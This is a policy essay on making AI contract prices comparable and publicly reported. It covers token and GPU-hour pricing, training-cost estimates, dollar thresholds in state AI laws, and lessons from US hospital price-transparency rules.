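The same notice suggests that reporting would cost a large AI seller very little. GSA estimates that a contractor with sales above $1 million would need 245 hours to set up an automated system and five hours a month to run it. At GSA's hourly rates, setup would cost about $22,600 and running the system about $3,900 a year. Contractors have disputed such estimates before. In 2015 GSA put the average reporting time at 31 minutes a month, while small businesses in an industry survey expected 38 hours. But even if the new figures were ten times too low, the cost would be small compared with a $10 million contract.

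### Publishing the contract itself

The United Kingdom's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, generally requires many public bodies to publish a copy of any contract worth more than £5 million, as well as its headline terms. They can withhold sensitive commercial information if an overriding public interest justifies it, but they must disclose that they have withheld something.

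This test is better for price disclosure than the SEC's materiality test, because a British public body has to find a public interest in withholding what it paid with public money. But the body that signed the contract decides first, and the supplier can argue that revealing its rates to rivals would harm its business. If the body accepts that argument for a £20 million AI contract, readers may see the total but not the price per token, just as they know the total of Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon but not the unit prices.

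Some AI purchases may not appear at all. If a department buys Claude through its existing cloud account, the published contract might be a general cloud agreement signed years earlier. A pay-as-you-go deal with no minimum, like the new OneGov offers, could start below the £5 million threshold and grow past it.

Governments can avoid much of the argument over redaction by stating in the invitation to tender that they will publish the price per million tokens or per GPU-hour. A supplier that bids on those terms can hardly claim later that it expected the price to stay secret.

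## Turning a contract into a comparable price

Even if a government publishes what it pays per million tokens or per GPU-hour, another buyer may not be able to compare that figure with its own. Anyone comparing two contracts has to work out what each buyer really paid and what it got.

### From price per token to price per task

If developer A charges $10 per million output tokens and its model uses 8,000 tokens on a task, the task costs 8 cents. If developer B charges $15 but its model uses only 3,000, the task costs 4.5 cents. B's price per token is 50% higher, yet B is 44% cheaper for this task.

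In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026), Chen and colleagues ran eight frontier models on 12 kinds of task and compared the total cost of every pair of models on each one. In 32% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more, by a factor of up to 28. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues attribute these reversals to the number of tokens that models use for reasoning and, in longer jobs, to the extra steps that some models take.

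Even when list prices rank models correctly by cost, they can exaggerate the gap. In *DuoCook* (2026), a test of how models plan in a cooking game, GPT-6 Astra's list prices were exactly twice those of Claude Opus 5 for every type of token. But Astra cost only 17% to 72% more per game, depending on the test conditions, because it used fewer tokens.

Part of the difference between models comes from the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens for DeepSeek-V3 and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. A larger vocabulary can hold more whole words, so it often needs fewer tokens for the same text, though the saving varies with language and document type. If a page takes 1,000 tokens on one model and 1,250 on another, a price of $4 per million tokens on the second equals $5 on the first. A buyer can correct for this by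 running the same sample of documents through both models and comparing the cost per page.

Reasoning tokens can make a bigger difference. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Most major providers hide this reasoning or show only a summary, but charge for all of it at the output rate. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens. At $20 per million, those tokens would add about 5 cents to the bill, however short the visible answer.

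A cheap model may reason more often than an expensive one. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes software that chooses a model for each request, reports that GPT-5-nano used reasoning tokens on 86% of queries and GPT-5.3-chat on only 12%. It adjusts for this with a "chattiness" ratio, which is a model's actual cost per query divided by what the query would have cost with an average amount of output. A model has a ratio of 1.5 if a query costs 3 cents but would have cost 2 cents with average output.

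### Caching, batches and speed

A customer who sends the same long document with many requests can have the provider store it in a cache, and later requests then read it at a much lower rate. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) gives these list prices from October 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | New input | Input read from cache | Input written to cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
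| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 12.50 | 50.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 6.25 | 25.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 20.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 10.00 |

The cache rates matter most for AI agents, which send a growing record of their work back to the model at every step. If an agent reads a million tokens from the cache, writes 50,000 to it and produces 20,000 tokens of output, the job costs $1.31 on Opus 5 and 85 cents on Opus 5.5, a fall of 35%. Comparing only the input and output prices would give a fall of 20%.

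Negotiated discounts can mislead in the same way. For this job on Opus 5.5, a customer who gets 20% off everything pays 68 cents, while one who gets 30% off output tokens pays 73 cents, even though the 30% discount looks better.

Other terms also change the price. With Opus 5.5, keeping text in the cache costs $5 per million tokens for five minutes and $8 for an hour. With GPT-6.1 Sol, input prices double and the output price rises by half for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. DeepSeek charges less during off-peak hours. Many providers also sell a slower batch service at a discount and a priority service at a premium. If batch tokens cost half as much, a company that sends 60% of its tokens in batches pays 30% less on average than one that sends none. A record of average prices would show this as a 30% discount, even though neither company negotiated one.

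To remove these effects, an analyst can price the same basket of work, with a fixed number of tokens of each type, under each contract. This requires data that separate the token types. The mathematics paper *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) reports the AI work behind it, including one task that used 8,663,579 tokens. The software didn't split them by type, so the paper lists the task as "unpriced". At GPT-6.1 Sol's rates, that many tokens would cost 87 cents if all came from the cache and about $87 if all were output.

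The amount charged is a better starting point than an estimate from list prices. *DuoCook* ran one model through OpenRouter, which can send requests to more expensive providers, and its list-price estimate was lower than the actual bill. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of how well models understand legal documents, avoids this problem for two of its models by using the charge returned with each request.

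### Adjusting for quality

A cheap wrong answer may be worth nothing to the buyer. One way to account for this is to divide the total bill by the number of correct answers. In July 2026 Moon gave several models 30 problems from a school mathematics competition, with these results:

| Model | Correct answers | Cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | 2.3 cents | 2.5 cents |
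| Claude Sonnet 5 | 137 of 150 (five attempts at each problem) | 7.0 cents | 7.7 cents |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | 21.6 cents | 21.6 cents |

Fable 5 cost nearly nine times as much per correct answer as Terra. Whether it was the worse deal depends on what a mistake costs. Fable 5 got two more problems right for an extra $5.78, or $2.89 each. A student checking homework would choose Terra, while a company that loses $100 for every wrong answer would choose Fable 5. No single quality adjustment suits both. (Thirty problems are also too few to say how often either model would be right in general.)

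Moon argues that a buyer purchases a "dated contract", not just a model's name, because the settings affect the price. Sonnet 5 lets customers choose how much effort it puts into reasoning, and the default is high, according to its documentation. But Moon's attempts cost 15% more when he explicitly requested high effort than when he omitted the setting, with no detectable difference in accuracy. Cost also varies a lot between attempts with identical settings. Half of the Fable 5 attempts cost less than about 10 cents, but one cost $1.99, so a comparison based on a handful of requests could easily be wrong.

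Buyers could instead pay for a guaranteed level of quality. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) describes a platform on which the buyer sets a minimum quality and providers bid to serve each task. The lowest bidder that meets the standard wins, and its payment is based on the second-lowest bid. In tests with Llama and Qwen models, the winner's margin ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the quality required. This suggests that a fixed price per token can be close to cost for some tasks and far above it for others. The tests simulated the bidding, so they don't show the margins providers actually earn.

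### Whether buyers can check the token count

Most of these calculations rely on the provider's own token count. If a provider charges $10 per million tokens but reports 25% more tokens than its model used, the real price is $12.50 per million.

A provider could inflate a bill for hidden reasoning by reporting tokens that its model never produced, or by adding low-effort text that doesn't improve the answer. Researchers began to take this problem seriously in 2025. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls it token inflation and argues that customers need a way to audit hidden reasoning.

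One proposed audit, *CoIn* (2025), has the provider submit a digital fingerprint of each block of hidden reasoning to an outside auditor, who counts the blocks and checks whether a sample of them is relevant to the answer. In tests, it caught up to 94.7% of inflated counts. *Predictive Auditing* describes a method called PALACE, which uses the question and answer to estimate how long the hidden reasoning should be. A third approach checks reported counts for statistical irregularities when the customer can read the reasoning. Even then, the count can be disputed because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way.

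*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested all three auditing methods against a simulated provider that tries to cheat, and all three failed. The provider could overstate its token count by about half even when the customer could read all the reasoning, and by far more when the reasoning was hidden. Each method relies on evidence that the provider supplies or can influence, so a dishonest provider can shape that evidence to pass. The paper doesn't show that any real provider overcharges, but a buyer who suspects overcharging can't currently prove it, and an honest provider can't easily show that its count is accurate.

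Moon compared the token usage that providers reported with the money deducted from his accounts, and the totals agreed to the cent. This confirms that the providers charged for the tokens they reported, but it doesn't show that the models used that many.

Hoque and colleagues suggest three ways to get independent evidence. Secure hardware could produce a signed record of what the model did, the provider could supply a cryptographic proof of the computation, or a third party could run the same request again. All three need the provider's cooperation, at least while the model is secret. Meanwhile, cost per task is a safer measure than price per token, because a buyer knows its total bill and how many tasks the model completed. An inflated token count leaves the price per token unchanged but raises the cost per task, which the buyer can compare with a rival provider's.

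### The price of a GPU-hour

Suppose a developer agrees to pay $1 billion for 300 million GPU-hours, uses only 80% of them, and receives $100 million in credits toward the same bill.

| What the figure includes | Calculation | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| The contract as signed | $1 billion ÷ 300 million | $3.33 |
| Unused hours | $1 billion ÷ 240 million | $4.17 |
| Unused hours and credits | $900 million ÷ 240 million | $3.75 |

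Which hours to count depends on the purpose. An investor who wants to know what a developer's compute costs should count only the hours the developer used. An agency investigating unfair treatment should usually count every hour the seller made available, because if two customers sign identical contracts and one leaves a fifth of its chips idle, the seller hasn't discriminated against it. Both the investor and the agency should exclude hours that went unused because the seller delivered the chips late.

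Credits are worth their face value only if the developer would have spent the money anyway. If half of the $100 million expires before the developer can use it, the last figure in the table rises from $3.75 to $3.96. Credits that work only for a service the developer doesn't need are worth even less.

The timing of payments also affects the effective price. Suppose the developer pays the whole $1 billion at the start for compute that it receives evenly over three years. If its cost of capital is 10% a year, this is equivalent to paying about $4.02 per contracted hour at the end of each year for that year's hours. A large customer that prepays could therefore get a lower hourly price than other customers without really paying less.

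Chips are harder to adjust for because their relative speed depends on the job. At Silicon Data's prices for late November 2026, a B200 cost 2.2 times as much per hour as an H100, so it was cheaper only for jobs it could do more than 2.2 times as fast.

Slow connections between chips also raise the real price. If chips rented at $3 an hour spend a quarter of their time waiting for data, each hour of actual computing costs $4. Good engineering can reduce this loss. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training software designed to let the chips calculate and communicate almost entirely at the same time. The chips' rental price wouldn't include the cost of that engineering.

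Unreliable equipment raises the price in a similar way. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly released family of models, reports that a full set of runs for one training stage needed about 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable. If a tenth of the hours are lost to breakdowns and the provider still charges for them, a price of $3 an hour becomes $3.33 per usable hour. A contract that refunds lost hours is therefore cheaper than one that charges for them at the same headline rate.

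Of all a contract's terms, analysts should be most reluctant to convert its length into dollars. A customer that can leave on 90 days' notice, as Anthropic can from early 2027 under its SpaceX contract, has a valuable option that a customer committed for ten years lacks. But the option's value depends on future chip prices, which nobody knows when the contract is signed, so it is better to compare contracts of similar length.

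### When the supplier invests in the buyer

Suppose the cloud company in the earlier example also pays $200 million for new shares in the developer. The investment lowers the price of compute only if the cloud company pays more for the shares than they are worth. Subtracting the full $200 million from the $1 billion gives a net price of $2.67 for each contracted hour, which is too low because it ignores the value of the shares the developer gave up.

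| Real value of the shares | Effect on the developer | Net payment | Price per contracted hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | Gains $50 million | $950 million | $3.17 |
| $200 million | None | $1 billion | $3.33 |
| $260 million | Loses $60 million | $1.06 billion | $3.53 |

A private company's shares have no market price. An analyst could use the price other investors paid in the same funding round, but the cloud company may have led the round and set that price. The compute contract can also raise the value of the shares, because a developer with guaranteed access to chips has better prospects than one without. The analyst then needs the value of the shares to work out the contract's price, but can't value the shares separately from the contract.

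Anthropic's stock-market listing makes this easier for any new investment, since an analyst can compare the price an investor pays with that day's share price. It doesn't help much with the investments Amazon and Google made years earlier, when Anthropic's value was negotiated. Rights to a share of a developer's revenue, which the FTC found in some of the partnerships it studied, are even harder to value because their cost depends on future sales.

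Accountants face a similar problem when they estimate the "fair value" of rarely traded assets. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends a comparable approach for compute, in which a developer may use a reasonable estimate for what it can't measure exactly but must document how it made the estimate. The same approach would work for shares, though the paper isn't about them.

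A range of net prices can be enough to reach a conclusion. If an unrelated start-up pays $3.60 an hour for the same service, it pays more than the developer under every share valuation in the table. If it pays $3.40, whether it pays more depends on what the shares were worth, and an investigator should say so instead of publishing a single figure.

### What a training run costs

The best-known published cost of a training run is DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million. According to the technical report, the initial training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the later training that shaped its answers took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours by $2 per hour, an assumed rental price for an H800.

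The $5.576 million figure is an estimate of what renting the GPU-hours for this run would have cost. DeepSeek did not pay that amount to a cloud company, because it used what it describes as its own cluster of 2,048 chips. The number of GPU-hours comes from the run, but the price of $2 per GPU-hour is an assumption, so the figure does not show what DeepSeek paid for compute.

The estimated cost depends heavily on the assumed hourly price. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 would need about 2.5 million GPU-hours and cost $2.9 million, which implies a price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour. The GPU-hours DeepSeek reported would cost $3.2 million at that price and $8.6 million at $3.10, the H100's index price in late November 2026.

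DeepSeek said plainly that the figure also excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. Casper and colleagues add that it omitted the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model whose outputs helped train DeepSeek-V3, and that DeepSeek had not reported this cost at the time. They call the accounting "myopic" and the result misleadingly low. That is a fair criticism of how many people used the number, but a little harsh on DeepSeek, which labelled it as the cost of the official training run alone.

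Unreported experiments can use more compute than reported ones. *DeepLoop* (2026), a small study of model design, used about 3,700 GPU-hours for its published language-modelling experiments and another 7,000 for exploratory work left out of the paper. At $2 per GPU-hour, the published experiments would cost $7,400, and all the work together would cost $21,400. The ratio of unreported to reported compute could be quite different at a frontier developer.

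*Olmo 3* objects to summarising a training run in a single dollar figure. It reports how long each stage took, including testing and repeated runs. Its cost of $2.75 million for the main training of its 32-billion-parameter model is only an illustration, which assumes a price of $2 an hour. Readers can substitute their own hourly price, which they could not do with only the total.

The choice of what to include matters even when a developer rents its chips. Suppose it rents 50,000 of them for a year at $2.50 per GPU-hour, when the market price is $3.10. Experiments for its new model take 150 million GPU-hours, and the final run then uses every chip for 90 days, or 108 million GPU-hours.

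| What "the cost of training" could mean | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Final run at the contract price | 108 million × $2.50 | $270 million |
| Final run at the market price | 108 million × $3.10 | $335 million |
| Final run and experiments at the contract price | 258 million × $2.50 | $645 million |
| All compute rented that year | 438 million × $2.50 | $1.095 billion |

A newspaper could report any of these as the cost of the model. The last is the cash the developer owes its supplier, but it covers 180 million hours unrelated to this model. Only the $2.50 would help another buyer negotiate.

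Estimates like these are also poor evidence about who gets cheaper compute. Du compares a training cost of $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3. Du finds no significant difference between US and Chinese developers in cost per operation, and concludes that the gap comes from better model design rather than cheaper inputs. DeepSeek did need far fewer operations, but its dollar figure rests on an assumed rental price, so it can't show whether DeepSeek paid more or less than OpenAI for the same computing.

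### Rules for counting training costs

Casper and colleagues propose seven accounting principles for safety laws that apply only to models above a certain size, so they worry mainly about developers who want a model to look smaller than it is.

1. Count all the technical costs and compute that a developer uses to develop the model, including experiments, discarded versions and models trained to teach it.
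2. Leave out what others spent on free, openly available models and data. To prevent abuse, a regulator might still count anything the same developer released shortly before, for example in the previous six months.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security threats, so that the rules don't discourage it.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available.
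5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check and that justifies every estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

The first principle is the most disputed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends counting only the training that leads to the final model, excluding repeated calculations and abandoned branches. Casper and colleagues reply that developers could then shift much of a project into exempt categories. Their rule prevents this, but it is hard to apply when one experiment contributes to five later models. They accept that some cases will stay unclear and rely on the itemised report to expose questionable choices.

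Of the seven principles, itemised reporting is the most useful for measuring prices. A reader who can see the hours for each activity can include or exclude experiments. The exemption for safety work makes little sense for this purpose, because an hour of safety testing costs the same as any other hour on the same chips. The principles also don't cover staff or hardware purchases, so even a complete count would understate the cost of developing a model.

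### Laws that set thresholds in dollars of compute

Several lawmakers have tried to define the most powerful models partly by training cost. The first prominent attempt was California's SB 1047, a safety bill the governor vetoed in September 2024. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated that cost from "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". For models made by further training a covered model, the thresholds were 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million.

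Because the law uses a market average instead of the price a developer actually paid, nobody has to work out the net price of a related-party deal. If it had used contract prices, a cloud company could have kept a developer below the threshold by charging it less for compute and taking more of its shares in return.

But the bill didn't specify which market prices to average, for which chips or for what length of contract, and it left the assessment to the developer. The choice of prices could easily determine whether the law applied. Based on the estimates in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 86 million GPU-hours. Published prices for an H100 in mid-2026 ranged from $0.94 to $7.40 an hour, so that run would cost between $81 million and $638 million.

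The dollar threshold would also have been hard to keep up to date. Inside Global Tech explains that, starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the threshold for operations but not the cost threshold, which would have risen with consumer prices. Compute prices often move quite differently from consumer prices.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with similar wording. The version first introduced counted the compute used "in training a model". The version the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted only the "final training run", which excluded all experiments. It also valued compute at "average published market prices", which are mostly list prices. A developer with a large discount could therefore have crossed the $100 million threshold after spending much less. If a register had begun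 to publish contract prices, the average might have fallen enough to exempt some developers.

None of this wording survived. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That complaint wasn't specifically about the cost test, but the amendment removed that test, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in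 the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois also passed over a compute-cost threshold in favor of ones based on operations and revenue. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have covered any model with a "compute cost" above $100 million, but didn't define the term. The bill went back to the Senate's assignments committee in May 2026, according to BillTrack50. In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which sets thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company's revenue already appears in its accounts, but calculating the cost of a training run requires choosing a rental price.

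## Who reports, what a record contains and how it is checked

To work out what a developer really pays for compute, an official needs to know the contract's price, the hours it covers, and any credits and share purchases tied to it. Often only the two companies that signed the contract have all of this information. A law that creates a price register must specify which of them reports, what they report, and how officials will catch mistakes and lies.

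The closest precedent is in American health care. Since January 2021 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal health agency, has required hospitals to post the prices they negotiate with each insurer. Since 2022 most private health plans have had to post their negotiated prices too, so anyone can look up the same deal in both the hospital's and the health plan's postings.

### Seller, buyer or both

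| Who reports | Coverage | Cost | Cross-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller only | Every large contract, if the seller is honest | A few companies set up reporting systems | None without an audit |
| Buyer only | Patchy, because hundreds of companies must each know they have to report | Spread over many companies that report rarely | None without an audit |
| Seller in full, buyer in brief | As for the seller, plus contracts the seller left out | Slightly more than for the seller alone | Possible for every contract |

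The third option is best, provided buyers have to report only what they know. Health plans show the danger of asking for more. New federal rules require a senior official to vouch for each plan's price files, but Groom Law Group's *The Price Is Right?* (2026) points out that most plans don't hold the data. A plan may instead sign an agreement for another party to vouch for the files. If that party also supplied the numbers, the second report does not independently check the first.

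An AI customer is in a better position to report because it pays its own bills. It could report the contract number, the dates, the amount it paid, the credits it used, and any money or investment it received from the seller. It shouldn't have to vouch for a token count it can't verify.

At $3 per GPU-hour, a reporting threshold of $10 million a year would cover anyone renting at least about 380 GPUs around the clock, but it would leave out the small start-ups most likely to be overpaying. Sellers could report the smaller contracts in one line per product, giving the number of contracts, the median price, and the prices at the 10th and 90th percentiles. Contracts with companies that the seller owns or invests in should have no threshold.

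### Contracts that forbid disclosure

Commercial contracts often forbid both parties from revealing the terms. A reporting law would have to override these clauses where they prevent a required report, and bar either company from suing or cancelling the contract because the other complied. The law could keep reports on existing contracts confidential and require publication only for new ones. This would reduce the risk of having to compensate companies for exposing their trade secrets.

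Hospitals also used to treat their negotiated prices as proprietary. The American Hospital Association sued to block the price rule and lost. Legal research supported by CHCF, a Californian health foundation, suggested that the hospitals' trade-secret claim was dubious. That is encouraging for a price register, but a compute contract also shows how many chips a developer will have and when, which could help a rival guess the size and date of the developer's next model. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for quantities and delivery dates than for the hourly price.

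Such details could go in a confidential part of the record. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes this kind of protection for technical information about models, which developers would report to a secure government office with a duty to protect trade secrets. A price register would also need an exemption from public-records requests and penalties for officials who leak confidential details. Companies would keep their usual right to sue anyone who stole the information.

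### The fields of a record

| Field | Reason |
|---|---|
| Contract number and version | Links the two sides' reports and preserves earlier terms |
| Seller and buyer, with their parent companies | Lets officials compare customers; a code can replace the buyer's name in public |
| Investment links | Identifies related-party deals |
| Dates of signing, start and end | Prices change quickly, and long contracts differ from short ones |
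| Sales channel | A marketplace may keep part of the price |
| Service and exact version | Prevents comparisons between different models or chips |
| Quantity | Turns a total into a price per unit |
| List price at signing | Gives the discount a fixed starting point |
| Contract price in dollars | Allows comparison even when the contract uses a formula |
| Minimum spend | Shows what the buyer promised in return |
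| Amounts billed and paid | Reveals later rebates |
| Credits | Reduce the net price, but may expire or have restrictions |
| Other products in the deal | Reveals bundles |
| Other payments between the parties | Covers loans, rebates and shares of revenue |
| Service level | A customer may get faster or more reliable service instead of a discount |
| Renewal and exit terms | A right to leave early has value |
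| Amendments | Show when and how the terms changed |

The dollar price needs its own field because many hospital contracts set a price as a percentage or a formula, and hospitals sometimes left these entries blank or wrote "n/a". CMS first asked for an estimated dollar amount. Its *CY 2026 OPPS and Ambulatory Surgical Center Final Rule* (2025) replaced that estimate from January 2026 with the median, the 10th and 90th percentiles and the number of payments, which hospitals must calculate from at least 12 months of payment records. An AI seller whose contract gives "40% off list" should likewise have to report what the customer paid per million tokens.

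The two records below are invented. The first is for the bank that gets 30% off for promising to spend $50 million. The second is for the developer that buys 300 million GPU-hours for $1 billion, which it pays here in equal quarterly installments.

| Field | Model access | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and version | M-0418, version 1 | C-0072, version 2 |
| Seller | Developer A; no parent | Cloud company C; no parent |
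| Buyer | B-7731, a bank; no parent | B-2204, a model developer; no parent |
| Investment links | None | Seller bought 2% of buyer for $200 million on the day of signing |
| Signed | 3 March 2027 | 12 February 2027 |
| Term | April 2027 to March 2030 | August 2027 to July 2030 |
| Channel | Direct | Direct |
| Service | Model X 4.1, standard speed | H100 chips in one linked cluster, US |
| Quantity this quarter | 900 billion new input tokens, 1 trillion cached, 200 billion output | 25 million GPU-hours available, 20 million used |
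| List price at signing | $3, $0.30 and $15 per million tokens | $4.50 per GPU-hour |
| Contract price | $2.10, $0.21 and $10.50 per million tokens | $3.33 per GPU-hour |
| Minimum spend | $50 million over three years; buyer pays any shortfall | $1 billion over three years, used or not |
| Billed this quarter | $4.2 million | $83.3 million |
| Credits this quarter | $300,000; valid for any model | $8.3 million; valid for compute only |
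| Paid this quarter | $3.9 million | $75 million |
| Other products | None | None |
| Other payments | None | None |
| Service level | 99.9% uptime; partial refund below that | Refund for hours lost to breakdowns |
| Renewal and exit | One year at no more than 10% above current rates; no early exit | One-year option at the same price; exit only after a serious breach |
| Amendments | None | Start moved from July to August 2027 |

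The bank's usage for the quarter would have cost $6 million at list prices. It paid 35% less because it used credits on top of its 30% contract discount. Credits also reduce the developer's price, from $3.33 to $3.00 per available hour. The developer's record doesn't establish whether the $200 million share purchase included a further discount, but an investigator who read it would know to check for one.

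### What a registry of AI models would already collect

Several researchers have proposed government registries of the models themselves. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), the fullest proposal, would have developers register a frontier model before releasing it. They would report the model's size, the computing used at each stage of training, the general type of hardware, the training data and any test results, but not prices.

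The same office could still run both registers. It would already have a verified identity for each developer and model, and the amount of compute used in each training run. If it also had the compute contracts, it could estimate what a run cost, which it could not do from either set of records alone.

But two of the proposal's shortcuts wouldn't suit prices. Developers could keep information current for only the most capable models in a family, even though each version has its own price. They would also confirm or correct their entries only twice a year. Mondaq's *Departments Finalize Transparency In Coverage Rules* reports that health insurers will update most of their price files quarterly instead of monthly from April 2027. Quarterly reports would probably suit AI contracts too, if companies also had to report new contracts and amendments within, say, 30 days.

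### How hospitals complied

Each hospital must post a machine-readable file that lists, for every service, the list price, the discounted cash price, the price negotiated with each health plan, and the lowest and highest negotiated prices. It must also show patients the prices of at least 300 services they can schedule in advance, or offer a price estimator.

For the first three and a half years, hospitals could arrange the main file however they liked. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed 16 organisations that represented users of the data or had studied it. GAO's *Health Care Transparency* (2024) describes password-protected files, missing billing codes, and knee replacements priced at over $1 million. One hospital might list a price for a whole stay and another a price per day. Many users relied on specialist companies to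 clean the data.

People who counted compliant hospitals got very different answers:

| Date | Who counted | Share compliant |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | CMS officials | 27% |
| November 2022 | CMS officials | 70% |
| January to March 2023 | Health department's inspector general | 54% |
| February 2023 | PatientRightsAdvocate.org | 24.5% |
| July 2023 | PatientRightsAdvocate.org | 36% |
| February 2024 | PatientRightsAdvocate.org | 34.5% |
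| November 2024 | PatientRightsAdvocate.org | 21% |
| September 2026 | PatientRightsAdvocate.org | 49% |

PatientRightsAdvocate.org, which campaigns for price transparency, reviews 2,000 hospitals each time. In early 2024 it found that 34.5% complied, and the most common fault was missing or badly incomplete prices (Becker's Hospital Review, *34.5% of hospitals complying with price transparency rule, report says*). The American Hospital Association calls the group's analysis flawed and prefers CMS's compliance estimate of 70%. The inspector general's estimate is probably the most reliable, because it came from a random sample and an auditor without a side in the dispute. HHS OIG's *Not All Selected Hospitals Complied With the Hospital Price Transparency Rule* found that 63 of 100 sampled hospitals complied. The estimated compliance rate for all 5,879 hospitals was lower because 30 of the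 100 came from the three largest health systems (Advisory Board, 2024).

In July 2024, CMS began requiring hospitals to use a standard file layout and to state in each file that the data were complete and accurate. These stricter requirements may partly explain the drop to 21% that autumn. PatientRightsAdvocate.org's *Majority of Hospitals Still Noncompliant with Hospital Price Transparency Rule* (2026) attributes the later rise to 49% largely to clearer instructions from CMS, which helped hospitals format their files correctly. Yet only 18% of hospitals gave dollar prices for at least half of their services. Many of the rest published formulas that readers couldn't use to calculate prices without more information, so a hospital can follow the rules and still publish little that a buyer can use.

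Insurers, by contrast, published too much. *What comes next for price transparency rules?* (Becker's ASC) cites research on 61 insurers which found that 91.8% of the rates they listed were "ghost rates", or prices for services the provider would almost never perform, such as a heart procedure by a psychiatrist. A register can avoid this problem by accepting a price only with the quantity sold.

Frontier AI has far fewer sellers than health care, but a large compute contract is more complicated than a hospital's price for an operation. A standard format from the start is therefore even more important than in health care.

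### What happened to hospital prices

Turquoise Health's *Is price transparency helping?* followed 37 common services at more than 200 hospitals from December 2021 to June 2024. High prices fell by 6.3% a year, while low prices rose by 3.4%. The government cites the fall in support of its new rules for insurers, but the rise matters just as much. If one hospital charges $10,000 for an operation and another charges $5,000, two and a half years at those rates would bring their prices to about $8,500 and $5,440. If the cheaper hospital does four times as many operations, total spending would rise slightly, from $30,000 to about $30,200.

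A more careful study, *Transparency, Repricing, and Price Convergence in Cancer Care* (2026), looked at 89 cancer services at 228 hospitals. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the disclosure of a service's prices, the yearly change in its inflation-adjusted price was 0.82 points lower. This is a correlation, and something else about those markets might explain it. TechTarget's *Hospital price transparency cuts costs, but limitations signal more work* attributes the study to researchers at a cancer hospital and at Turquoise Health, which sells price data and so benefits if people believe disclosure works.

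*The hospital price transparency rule is working* (Yaraghi and Pan, 2025) compared Florida hospitals that followed the rule with ones that didn't. Patients who paid for planned treatment themselves moved towards hospitals that had posted prices, and those hospitals simplified their pricing for these patients. Nothing similar happened for insured patients. KFF Health News' *Trump Required Hospitals To Post Their Prices for Patients* mentions a 2024 study of a New York initiative that found a marginal increase in billed charges.

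Disclosure probably narrowed the gap between expensive and cheap hospitals, but nobody has shown that it lowered total spending. The Congressional Budget Office had expected only "very small" price reductions, because it attributed high prices mainly to hospitals' market power. Frontier AI also has few sellers. Its large customers pay their own bills and employ negotiators, so they resemble insurers more than patients and would be more likely to use the data.

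### Checking what companies report

CMS mostly checked whether hospitals had filled in the required fields. It did not routinely check that the prices were right, and it told GAO it lacked the staff to do so for so much data. It also did not know every insurer a hospital dealt with, so it could not tell which prices were missing.

A register with reports from both sides could do better, in four steps:

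1. Software rejects any record with an empty field, and asks about implausible entries, such as a token price ten times the list price.
2. It matches the buyer's report with the seller's by contract number. If the amounts paid differ by more than 1%, say, both companies have 30 days to explain.
3. Auditors compare invoices and bank payments with the records, for unexplained differences and for a random sample of the rest.
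4. They check that a seller's reported contracts, plus its smaller sales, add up to the revenue in its audited accounts.

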